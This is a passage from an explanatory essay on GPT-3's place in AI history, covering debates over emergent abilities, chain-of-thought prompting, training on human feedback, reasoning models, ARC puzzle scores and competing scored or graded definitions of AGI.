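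Du and colleagues repeated the analysis of the exam questions with two graded scores, and the threshold remained. One was the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. A model that knows nothing and gives each of four options 25 per cent gets

$$(1 - 0.25)^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$$

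The Brier score improved before the threshold, but only because the models became less confident in their guesses, and it was still no better than 0.75. This matters for Schaeffer and colleagues' argument because they had used the Brier score to show that jumps disappeared in another family of models, Google's LaMDA.

Du and colleagues found a point where improvement starts, after which accuracy rises gradually. Their loss figure of 2.2 cannot be applied to GPT-3, because loss depends on the training text and the tokenizer. They also checked the graded scores on only two of the four tasks. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists agreed Schaeffer and colleagues' work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence, and *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness as contested in 2026.

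### Luck in training

Nearly all of these studies used one trained model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025, revised February 2026) instead trained small transformers from 200 different random starts at each size. They trained the models on sums with numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

At many sizes, some networks had learned a method that worked on the longer sums and others had not, with few in between. As the networks grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually. A researcher who trained only one network per size could therefore get a smooth curve or an abrupt one, depending on luck. If the chance of learning a skill is 20, 50 and 80 per cent at three successive sizes, someone who trains one network of each size will see two failures followed by a success about a third of the time ($0.8 \times 0.5 \times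 0.8 = 0.32$), and may conclude that the largest size was necessary.

These findings count partly against both sides of the dispute. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a graded score, so scoring does not explain them. But some networks succeeded at sizes well below the one at which most did, so the size at which an ability appears in a single series of models can be misleading. Networks with only one layer never managed the longer sums, so there was also a real minimum.

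Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern on MMLU with Qwen2.5, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They could not afford to train these models from scratch 80 times, so they reset the last part of the network at random and continued training on text that was one-tenth MMLU questions. Some copies of the half-billion-parameter model scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format, and the rest scored 25 per cent or more. All copies of a model three times as large scored at about chance level or above. Nobody has done this with a model of GPT-3's size, and partly resetting a model is not the same as training it again from scratch.

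### Predicting the next jump

If the jumps are partly real, predicting them would be useful. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning a model on a task makes the ability to do it appear at a smaller scale. They fine-tuned small models on varying amounts of data and fitted a curve to estimate when the ability would appear without fine-tuning. In some cases, this correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability.

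*Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) addresses a gap in the scoring argument. Schaeffer and colleagues' formula uses the probability of the correct token, but software often takes the most probable token, so the output is right only if the correct token ranks first. If its probability rises from 0.30 to 0.35 while its closest rival stays at 0.33, the output changes from always wrong to always right. The paper proposes a scaling law for the rank of the correct token. Under this law, longer answers again produce a sharper bend.

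*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) takes the opposite side. It reports sudden changes in small models and cites GPT-3 as large-scale evidence that a model's internal representations cross thresholds. The GPT-3 results cannot support this, because Brown and colleagues measured the answers of eight models and did not study their internal representations.

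### What was "emergent" about GPT-3

The word "emergent" conflates whether performance rises abruptly with model size, whether anyone could have predicted the rise, and whether the ability matters. These questions have different answers for GPT-3.

On most tasks the curve was not abrupt. Three-digit addition is the best candidate for a jump, and the scoring argument explains part of it. If every answer had three independent digits, a model that got each digit right 46 per cent of the time would score 10 per cent, and one that got each digit right 93 per cent of the time would score 80 per cent. An eightfold rise in the score could therefore come from a doubling of per-digit accuracy. Doubling is still a lot for one step in size, but OpenAI trained no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so nobody can tell whether the change was sudden or only fast. It also trained GPT-3 just once,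 so chance may have affected the result.

The rise in MMLU scores cannot come from long answers, because each answer is a single letter. Du and colleagues' results make a real threshold plausible, but it may have been in handling the multiple-choice format more than in knowledge or reasoning. The much smaller GPT-2 had beaten chance on MMLU after fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions.

Predicting GPT-3's abilities was much harder than predicting its loss. Branwen knew of nobody who had made numerical forecasts of them. Schaeffer and colleagues' smooth curves suggest that a graded score might have helped, but they drew those curves after they had the largest model's results. Even if Snell and colleagues' method had existed in 2020, it might not have predicted far enough ahead, because GPT-3 used nearly 14 times as much computing power as the 13-billion-parameter model.

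Predictions of failure were no more accurate. Brown and colleagues had suspected that GPT-3 failed at WiC because it processes text from left to right. In 2022 the largest PaLM model, which also processes text from left to right but was trained with about eight times as much computation, scored well above chance on the same test.

An ability's importance has little to do with whether it improves smoothly or suddenly as models grow. Wei and colleagues point out that GPT-3 set new records on TriviaQA and PIQA, although its scores on both had risen smoothly with size. They say that results like these, in which a general model given a few examples beat specialised ones, changed how researchers thought about language models. Three-digit addition improved far more steeply with size. It was interesting as a sign that a network trained only to predict text could learn a procedure, but it had no practical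 use, because GPT-3 got one sum in five wrong and pocket calculators already did such sums perfectly.

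## What GPT-3 lacked, and later models also called turning points, 2021–2025

A calculator would have fixed GPT-3's arithmetic errors, but it would have helped much less with word problems, where the hard part is deciding what to calculate. After 2020, researchers found ways to make similar models better at word problems, at doing what users ask and, eventually, at solving unfamiliar puzzles. How much each change helped gives a rough idea of what GPT-3 lacked.

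### Working written out step by step

GPT-3 does a fixed amount of calculation for each token. If it has to answer a word problem immediately, it must complete all the steps before it writes the first token of the answer. Writing the steps down lets it use each one to work out the next, as a person does with pencil and paper.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to write out their working by changing the solved examples in the prompt. Suppose an example asks how many eggs are left if someone buys four boxes of six and breaks five. An ordinary few-shot prompt gives only the answer, 19. A chain-of-thought prompt also shows that four boxes hold 4 × 6 = 24 eggs and that 24 − 5 = 19. After eight examples like this, a large model usually writes out its working for the new problem too.

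On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the change raised the score of text-davinci-002, a later member of the GPT-3 family, from 15.6 to 46.9 per cent. Fine-tuning the original GPT-3 on such problems had achieved only 33 per cent. When Wei and colleagues added a calculator to do the model's arithmetic, the score rose only to 49.6 per cent, so most of the remaining mistakes were not in arithmetic. Current models solve nearly all of these problems.

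Wei and colleagues also tested whether writing out the working caused the improvement. Google's LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, scored 6.5 per cent with ordinary examples and 14.3 per cent with worked ones. It did no better than with ordinary examples when it wrote only an equation before the answer, gave its reasons after the answer, or wrote a row of dots, which provides extra computation without any content. In the GPT-3 family, models with up to 6.7 billion parameters did slightly worse with worked examples than with ordinary ones. The researchers noticed that small models often wrote fluent but illogical working.

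Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that a large model did not need the examples. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write its working, and then prompted it a second time for the final answer. This took text-davinci-002 from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent on GSM8K. They also tested the original 2020 version of GPT-3, using MultiArith, an easier set of problems that each take several steps. The figures are percentages correct:

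| Prompt | Original GPT-3 | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.3 | 8.0 | 17.7 |
| Eight examples with answers | 8.1 | 14.0 | 33.7 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 19.0 | 47.8 | 78.7 |
| Eight examples with working | 44.3 | 36.8 | 93.0 |

In the first column, GPT-3's score rose from 8.1 to 44.3 per cent when the examples included working, with no change to the model. So GPT-3 could already do more in 2020 than Brown and colleagues' tests had shown, and nostalgebraist's critics had been right to suspect the prompts. The later models gained much more from "Let's think step by step" alone than GPT-3 did, probably because OpenAI had trained them to follow instructions, though it published too little about their training to rule out other causes.

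Kojima and colleagues suggest that a single phrase that works on so many tasks may be drawing out a broad ability to reason. But in their own tests, the phrase did not help with common-sense questions, and its wording mattered a great deal. "Let's think" on its own gave 57.5 per cent accuracy on MultiArith, while "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5, slightly worse than adding nothing.

### Training on what people want

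GPT-3 often failed to do what a user asked because it was trained to continue documents, and in many documents one instruction follows another. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes a deliberately chosen example, a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with more requests for stories, while InstructGPT, the fine-tuned version introduced in the paper, wrote about the frog.

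Ouyang and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, hired about 40 contractors and trained InstructGPT in three stages:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to a variety of requests, some that they had made up themselves and some from users of OpenAI's API. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, models wrote several answers each and the contractors ranked them. The researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
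3. The fine-tuned model wrote answers to 31,000 further prompts, and the reward model scored them. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error, adjusted the first model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model turns rankings into numbers by treating the difference between two scores as a prediction of which answer a person would prefer:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

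Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of answers A and B. If the scores are equal, the prediction is 50 per cent, and if A scores two points more than B, it is about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions match the contractors' rankings as closely as possible.

The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent if GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the text provided, 21 per cent of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41 per cent of GPT-3's. The last stage of InstructGPT's training took less than 2 per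 cent of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3.

People were judging how useful the answers were, so these results do not mean that the small model knew more or reasoned better than GPT-3. A clear answer from a less knowledgeable model is more useful than a list of further questions. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 at translating French and on two reading tests, although mixing ordinary text into the last stage of training narrowed the gap. It also went along with false premises, offering several theories when Ouyang and colleagues asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating.

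InstructGPT generalised to following instructions in other languages and answering questions about computer code, though these made up very little of its fine-tuning data. GPT-3 could do the same tasks with careful prompting, so the fine-tuning seems to have taught the model when to use abilities it already had. That was a large part of what GPT-3 lacked for ordinary users.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a web page at the end of November 2022, but the largest changes to the underlying model had come earlier. OpenAI says it fine-tuned ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early that year, using much the same method as for InstructGPT, but on conversations. AIwire (2022) reports that OpenAI had trained the GPT-3.5 models on a mixture of text and code.

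ChatGPT's release in November changed how people used the model. They no longer had to write a prompt that looked like the beginning of a document. They could ask a question, then ask for a correction if the answer was wrong. They also didn't need to be programmers or wait for access to the API. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) cites estimates that ChatGPT had 100 million users by January, two months after its release.

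According to VentureBeat (2022), OpenAI announced text-davinci-003, another GPT-3.5 model trained with human feedback, the same week as ChatGPT and offered it to developers through the API. It attracted far less attention than ChatGPT, so better answers alone can't explain why so many people began using ChatGPT, and the form in which it was offered probably mattered too.

### GPT-4

The next large change in the model itself came in March 2023, with GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report (2023)*, GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated version of the bar exam that American lawyers must pass, better than about 90 per cent of the people who take it. GPT-3.5 had scored 213, better than about 10 per cent. Some of the exam questions GPT-4 faced had appeared in its training data, so OpenAI also calculated scores without them and reported whichever was lower.

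The comparison with people was too generous to GPT-4. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) describes a re-analysis by Martinez, who compared GPT-4 with more representative groups. GPT-4 scored at the 68th percentile among people who took the exam in July and at the 45th among those who had qualified as lawyers. On the written parts, it reached only the 15th percentile of qualified lawyers. GPT-4 still improved on GPT-3.5 and could pass the exam, but these results qualify any claim that it had reached human level.

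In the terms of the earlier definitions, GPT-4 raised performance across much of the range of tasks that GPT-3 could attempt. OpenAI did not publish its size or how much computing power it used, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the gain came from scale.

### Models trained to reason at length

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, its first model trained to write out long reasoning before answering. In December it announced a stronger successor, o3. These reasoning models combine the two earlier changes. Wei and colleagues had used a prompt to get written reasoning, and Ouyang and colleagues had used reinforcement learning to make good answers more likely. Reasoning models use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning they write.

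OpenAI has not published the full method, but the general approach is well known. A model tries a problem many times, and a program checks the final answers, which is easy for mathematics and much computer code. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the choices that led to correct answers. Suppose three of ten attempts succeed, and in all three the model tested its answer before finishing. Over many problems, this training will favour testing answers, even though nobody wrote an example of it.

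Reasoning models also use much more computation for each answer. Extra computation had already helped models without the new training. Google's PaLM solved 43 per cent of GSM8K problems when Kojima and colleagues told it to think step by step. When they ran it 40 times on each problem and took the most common answer, it solved 70 per cent. Wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so the correct answer can be the most common one even when more than half of the attempts fail.

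### The ARC puzzles since GPT-3

Chollet's ARC puzzles, with their hidden rules for changing coloured grids, are one of the few tests that people have used on models from GPT-3 to those of 2026. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format as the original set, ARC-AGI-1, but harder rules, often several combined in one puzzle. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, published most of the scores below. They are percentages of puzzles solved:

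| System | Date of result | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0 | – | Not described |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 5 | – | Not described |
| o3-preview, 6 attempts per puzzle | December 2024 | 75.7 | – | Trained on ARC puzzles, $26 per puzzle |
| o3-preview, 1,024 attempts | December 2024 | 87.5 | – | Trained on ARC puzzles, $4,560 per puzzle |
| o1-pro, low setting | May 2025 | 23.3 | 0.9 | Model on general sale |
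| o3, medium setting | May 2025 | 53.0 | 3.0 | Released version |
| Winners of the 2025 ARC competition | 2025 | – | 24 | Small models, trained on artificial puzzles |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that GPT-3 scored zero and GPT-4 close to zero. GPT-3's limit on prompt length may have contributed to its score. ARC puzzles use grids of up to 900 squares, so two example pairs and a new grid could take 4,500 tokens even at one token per square, more than twice what GPT-3 could read at once. However, many puzzles are much smaller, and GPT-4o, which had no such limit, still solved only one in twenty.

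The December 2024 jump came under very different test conditions. OpenAI had trained o3-preview on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. The test used 100 unpublished puzzles, so the model could not simply have memorised them, but it had been trained on similar ones. With six attempts per puzzle, each attempt used about 56,000 tokens, 27 times as many as GPT-3 could fit in its prompt and answer combined. Increasing the number of attempts from 6 to 1,024 roughly halved the number of errors. ARC Prize paid people about 5 dollars to solve a puzzle.

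The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the preview. ARC Prize found in May that its medium setting solved 53 per cent of ARC-AGI-1, well below either of the preview's results. ARC Prize says the preview used close to the maximum computation available. A graph from GPT-4o through o3-preview to the systems of 2026, which solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-1, therefore reflects changes in practice and budget as well as in the models. About a year after the preview, the cost per puzzle had fallen from roughly 4,500 dollars to 12 with GPT-5.2, largely because it ran fewer attempts in parallel.

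The reasoning models of early 2025 looked much less impressive on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The paper that introduced them, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), reports that no system scored above 3 per cent in May 2025 and treats anything under 5 per cent as possible noise. People could solve the puzzles, since the designers kept only those that at least two human testers had solved. The winners of the 2025 ARC competition later reached 24 per cent with small models.

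The winners needed hundreds of thousands of artificial practice puzzles to do this, which makes their score less impressive by Chollet's definition. The software around a model can also affect its score. On the newer ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own software for managing its context, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

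### GPT-3 and its rivals

Each of the main candidates for a turning point changed something different:

| Candidate | Method | Capability | Evidence | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | A network in which tokens draw on one another in parallel, so it trains quickly on modern chips | Better translation | Little about generality, since each model did one task | Almost all later language models use it |
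| GPT-2, 2019 | Tasks written as text, without fine-tuning | Many tasks, most of them done badly | Predicting text teaches a model other tasks | Mainly on researchers, including those who built GPT-3 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Examples in the prompt worked well enough to use | Sometimes matched fine-tuned systems | Gains continued through a 100-fold increase in size | Similar models from other companies, and products built on prompts |
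| ChatGPT, 2022 | Conversation in place of prompt-writing | Little beyond other GPT-3.5 models | Millions of people wanted a general assistant | Public use, and a place in company plans |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | Reinforcement learning on long working | New puzzles that GPT-4o could not solve | More pretraining is not the only way to improve | More investment in later training and in computation per answer |

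The transformer is arguably the most important invention on the list, because GPT-3 would not have existed without it. But its designers at Google built it for translation, and in 2017 nobody could have called it a general system. GPT-2 used the idea of giving tasks in text before GPT-3 did, so the case for choosing GPT-3 instead depends on how much better the idea worked in GPT-3. ChatGPT and the reasoning models are stronger rivals to GPT-3 than either of these, because each did something important that GPT-3 did not.

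The best case for ChatGPT as a turning point starts from definitions of AGI based on work. A system cannot take over much work if only programmers can give it tasks and they must search for the right wording each time. GPT-3 had breadth, but most people had no practical way to use it. ChatGPT let them bring whatever task they had, and its success affected budgets more visibly than GPT-3's did. MIT Technology Review reports that Microsoft was building OpenAI's technology into Office under a $10 billion deal, ten times its 2019 investment.

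Still, ChatGPT depended on GPT-3. OpenAI collected many of the requests used to train InstructGPT from people already using the GPT-3 family through the API. Huawei, Naver, DeepMind and others had also built models larger than GPT-3 before ChatGPT existed. ChatGPT probably had more influence on the public and ordinary companies, while GPT-3 probably had more influence on what AI laboratories chose to build.

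Chollet made the best case for reasoning models as a turning point, in ARC Prize's article on o3. He thinks of a language model as a store of millions of small programs acquired from text. A prompt fetches one of them and runs it, which can make the model very skilled at familiar tasks, but it fails when a task needs a program that isn't in the store. He suggests that o3 searches through many possible chains of thought to assemble a new program for each puzzle, though he admits this is speculation. On this view, GPT-3 and its larger successors could do a wide range of tasks but couldn't handle novel ones, and o3 was the "qualitative shift". The scores partly support him. Four years of development after GPT-3 added 5 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, and the move to reasoning models then added more than 70 in less than a year.

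ARC-AGI-1 may not require much intelligence, which would weaken this argument. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks whether o3's success shows that o3 is intelligent or that the test is a limited measure of intelligence. According to ARC Prize's own article, simple programs that try huge numbers of possible rules could solve up to half of the puzzles, and a combination of systems from its competition that used little computing power had reached 81 per cent on a private set. GPT-4o's 5 per cent was therefore remarkably bad, but beating it by 70 points did not require anything close to a human mind. The released version of o3 also failed almost completely on ARC-AGI-2, so its ability to handle new puzzles was still limited. GPT-6 Astra's score on the games of ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence that models of this kind can handle new problems.

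The other difficulty is his claim that o3's improvement "proves that architecture is everything". He is probably right that a larger GPT-4 would not have solved the puzzles. But o3 searches through chains of thought written by a pretrained language model, and in 2022 writing out the steps had helped only large models. With eight worked examples, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 solved 44 per cent of MultiArith problems, while the 6.7-billion version solved 6 per cent. Developers have since trained much smaller models to reason well, so models no longer need to be that large. But researchers seem to have first obtained a model whose written reasoning was worth improving by building large ones.

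## Graded and scored definitions of AGI, 2023–2026

By 2023 language models could attempt almost any task that could be described in words, but their performance was very uneven. GPT-4 passed the American bar exam but solved almost none of Chollet's ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. A definition of AGI with a single threshold is not much use for such a system, because it either counts GPT-4 as AGI, which hides its failures, or puts it in the same category as a chess program. It also doesn't measure whether a new model is closer to AGI than the previous year's.

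Forecasts depend heavily on where the threshold for AGI is set. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares two answers from the same 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. According to RAND, part of the 69-year gap arises because full automation also requires companies to put the machines to work. Rewording a question about the same milestone can also move the answer by 10 to 15 years. Even people who use the same definition and the same data reach very different dates.

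### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier accounts, from the Turing test to OpenAI's Charter, and proposed a table in place of a threshold. The columns separate narrow systems from general ones, and the rows compare performance with that of people. The examples are theirs, from 2023 and 2024:

| Level | Performance on most tasks in scope | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
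| 0: No AI | – | Calculator | People hired online for small tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
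| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | Stockfish, AlphaFold | None yet |

Morris and colleagues rate a general system at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does better on some. In September 2023, the leading chatbots wrote short essays and simple programs at the Competent level but were still at the Emerging level in mathematics, factual accuracy and most other tasks, so they were rated "Emerging AGI".

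Several rival definitions of AGI correspond to different levels in the table. A 2023 argument that the best language models were already AGI because they were so general applies the term to Level 1. Legg's description of a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can do fits Level 2, and Morris and colleagues place the Charter's definition at Level 4. Two people who disagree about whether GPT-4 was AGI might therefore agree about its level.

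The system only has to show that it can do the tasks. Employers don't have to adopt it first, as they do under definitions based on employment. The tasks should be ones that people value outside the laboratory, even if they are hard to score automatically. Being able to do physical tasks makes a system more general, but AGI doesn't require it.

Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. A consultant does substantial work, such as summarising a set of documents, but only when asked. An agent works entirely by itself. Morris and colleagues expected Emerging AGI to be good enough to act as a consultant, and thought full autonomy would probably need Level 4 AGI.

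The scheme doesn't include a test. Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks or fix the share that a system must pass. Their table requires "most" tasks, but they later suggest that the share should be very high, though probably below 100 per cent. A system that is Competent at 60 per cent of tasks would be at Level 2 under the first standard but not the second. They admit that their placements are approximate.

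GPT-3 is not in the table. Judging from its test results, it would probably belong at the bottom of Level 1 in the general column. It did better than untrained people on MMLU, the 57-subject exam, but no better than guessing on some questions that most adults find easy. Morris and colleagues also require a general system to learn new skills and detect when it needs help. GPT-3 learned only a little from its prompt, and its confidence poorly predicted its accuracy.

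GPT-3's level also depends on who writes the prompt. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2 as Expert in principle but suggest it may be only Competent in practice, because most people can't write the prompts needed to get its best pictures. GPT-3's score on one set of word problems rose more than fivefold once researchers put worked solutions in the prompt.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to a single general column and propose five levels of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. The fourth requires success in most human cognitive domains. *Defining AI Agents* describes the difference as one between how well a system does across its tasks and how many kinds of task it has mastered. Neither scheme produces a number, so neither can measure a small improvement.

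### Ten abilities at 10 per cent each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores each system from 0 to 100 per cent, where 100 means AGI. Hendrycks led the team that made the MMLU benchmark, and the paper's 33 authors include Gary Marcus.

The score rests on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, which most modern intelligence tests follow. Over about a century, psychologists gave people many tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. If people who remember digits well also remember words well, tests of the two probably draw on one ability. The theory arranges these abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow ones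 at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a list of 16 broad abilities by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, another of the 33 authors. The AGI score leaves out six that are physical or sensory, such as smell and touch.

Hendrycks and colleagues give each of their ten abilities a weight of 10 per cent. These are the points for GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025, in the current version of their paper:

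| Ability | An example of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Working out a probability with dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Putting nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
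| Long-term memory storage | Recalling an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil; not making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Finding a way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Saying which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copying text against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 scored zero in reasoning, memory storage, vision and hearing, while GPT-5 scored zero only in memory storage. OpenAI has since released several newer models, so GPT-5's overall score of 57 per cent reflects the state of AI in 2025.

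A third of the 30-point rise came from vision and hearing, so the increase partly reflects new kinds of input. A model that handles only text, as GPT-3 did, loses all 20 points for vision and hearing and another 8 for remembering sounds and images, so it cannot score above 72. Hendrycks and colleagues did not score GPT-3, but it was weaker than GPT-4 at mathematics and at reading long documents, so its total would almost certainly have been below GPT-4's 27.

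GPT-3 had the same weakness in memory storage, since it kept nothing from one prompt to the next. Developers get round this by putting everything relevant into the prompt again, which works much better now that models accept far longer prompts. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that long prompts use a lot of computing power and won't be enough for work that builds on weeks of experience. Similarly, a search engine can supply facts that a model would otherwise make up, but it doesn't make the model's own recall more reliable.

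The totals look somewhat more precise than they are. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks but provide no fixed set of questions, so that developers can't train a model on the exact test. As a result, two graders may give different scores. In an earlier version of the paper, GPT-5 scored 58 per cent.

Another difficulty is that psychologists developed the theory by testing people. Aguilera Briones regards it as an open question whether the adapted tests measure the same property in machines. In people, a large vocabulary tends to go with good reasoning, so a vocabulary test gives evidence of both. A dictionary on a computer has a perfect vocabulary but cannot reason. Aguilera Briones also points out that although the theory originated independently, the choices that turned it into an AGI score, such as the equal weights, did not. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could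 be reasonable.

The top of the scale may be higher than its name suggests. The sample questions cover calculus, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of a particular pose in ancient sculpture, and many well-educated adults would miss at least one. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 per cent means mastery of everything they test, which is more than having a college degree, so some people with degrees would fall short of AGI.

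### The trouble with averages

Adding up ten scores lets a strength make up for a weakness. A system with 100 per cent in nine abilities and zero in the tenth gets

$$\frac{9 \times 100 + 0}{10} = 90$$

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system scoring 90 per cent but unable to store memories would have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues for a different kind of average. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the whole result zero:

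$$\left(100^9 \times 0\right)^{1/10} = 0$$

Both are members of a family of averages with an adjustable exponent $p$:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the scores. When $p = 1$, $M_p$ is the ordinary average, and as $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. Lower values of $p$ give more weight to the weakest abilities. Fourati averages $M_p$ over values of $p$ from −1 to 1, which gives 7 per cent for GPT-4 and 24 per cent for GPT-5.

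The argument for this is that abilities depend on one another. A person with no working memory could not reason well, however good the rest of the brain was, and the weakest part of an engine can limit its power. Fourati adds that 24 per cent is closer than 58 per cent to GPT-5's scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which were between 10 and 18 per cent. That is weak support, because there is no reason to expect a percentage of puzzles solved to match a percentage of human ability.

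The stricter averages also depend heavily on small choices in the calculation. One of GPT-5's scores is zero, which would normally make its geometric mean zero, but Fourati reports 16 per cent because the calculation replaces the zero with a tiny positive number. In the example with nine perfect scores, replacing the zero with a millionth of the full score gives a geometric mean of 25 per cent, and replacing it with a thousandth gives the same system 50 per cent.

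How one divides the abilities matters just as much. McGrew's list of 16 treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. GPT-5 earned 4 of the 20 points for the two, so it would score 20 per cent on the combined ability. With nine abilities instead of ten, its ordinary average would rise only from 57 to 61 per cent, but its geometric mean would rise from zero to about 54 per cent.

Treating any single zero as disqualifying also gives strange results for people. Someone born deaf might score zero for hearing, but nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence. How much a weakness matters depends on the work. A translator who forgot yesterday's documents could still translate today's, but a project manager with the same problem could not do the job. No single average can represent both cases, which is a good reason to look at the separate scores.

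### Profiles in place of a score

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, by Burnell and colleagues, gives no total score. Its authors include Morris and Legg, who both worked on the table of levels. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The framework does not score speed separately, because speed depends partly on hardware.

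The system first takes many tests of each faculty, in varied formats, and an outside organisation checks the results. A large sample of people then takes the same tests under the same conditions, including any examples in the prompt and any tools. The resulting profile shows what percentage of the people the system outperformed on each faculty. Generative models can give quite different answers when asked the same question twice, so each percentage also needs a margin of error.

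In 2023, Morris and colleagues compared a system with people who have the relevant skill, but Burnell and colleagues propose comparing it with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. This change makes some tasks much easier to pass. Half of the adults in such a sample may remember little calculus, so a system could beat the median with a performance that would be poor for an engineering student.

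In another respect, the standard is high. Burnell and colleagues regard a score below the median in even one of the ten faculties as a sign that a system will struggle with some real tasks, but few people score above the median in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ would. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share must be larger, but a system that met the standard would still have more even abilities than most of the people in the sample.

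The framework is still a plan for measuring systems, and the three profiles in the paper are of imaginary ones. Good tests are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. The lack of good tests for learning is the most serious gap for anyone who accepts Chollet's view of intelligence. Burnell and colleagues also want to test the whole system, including its tools and the software around the model. That is what people use, but the same model can then seem more or less intelligent depending on its software, as GPT-6 Astra did in its two scores on ARC-AGI-3.

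### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

A profile is of little help when a contract depends on whether AGI has been achieved, as OpenAI's contract with Microsoft did for several years. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) explains that if OpenAI declared AGI, Microsoft could lose part of its rights to OpenAI's models and products. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from a loose definition and Microsoft from a strict one.

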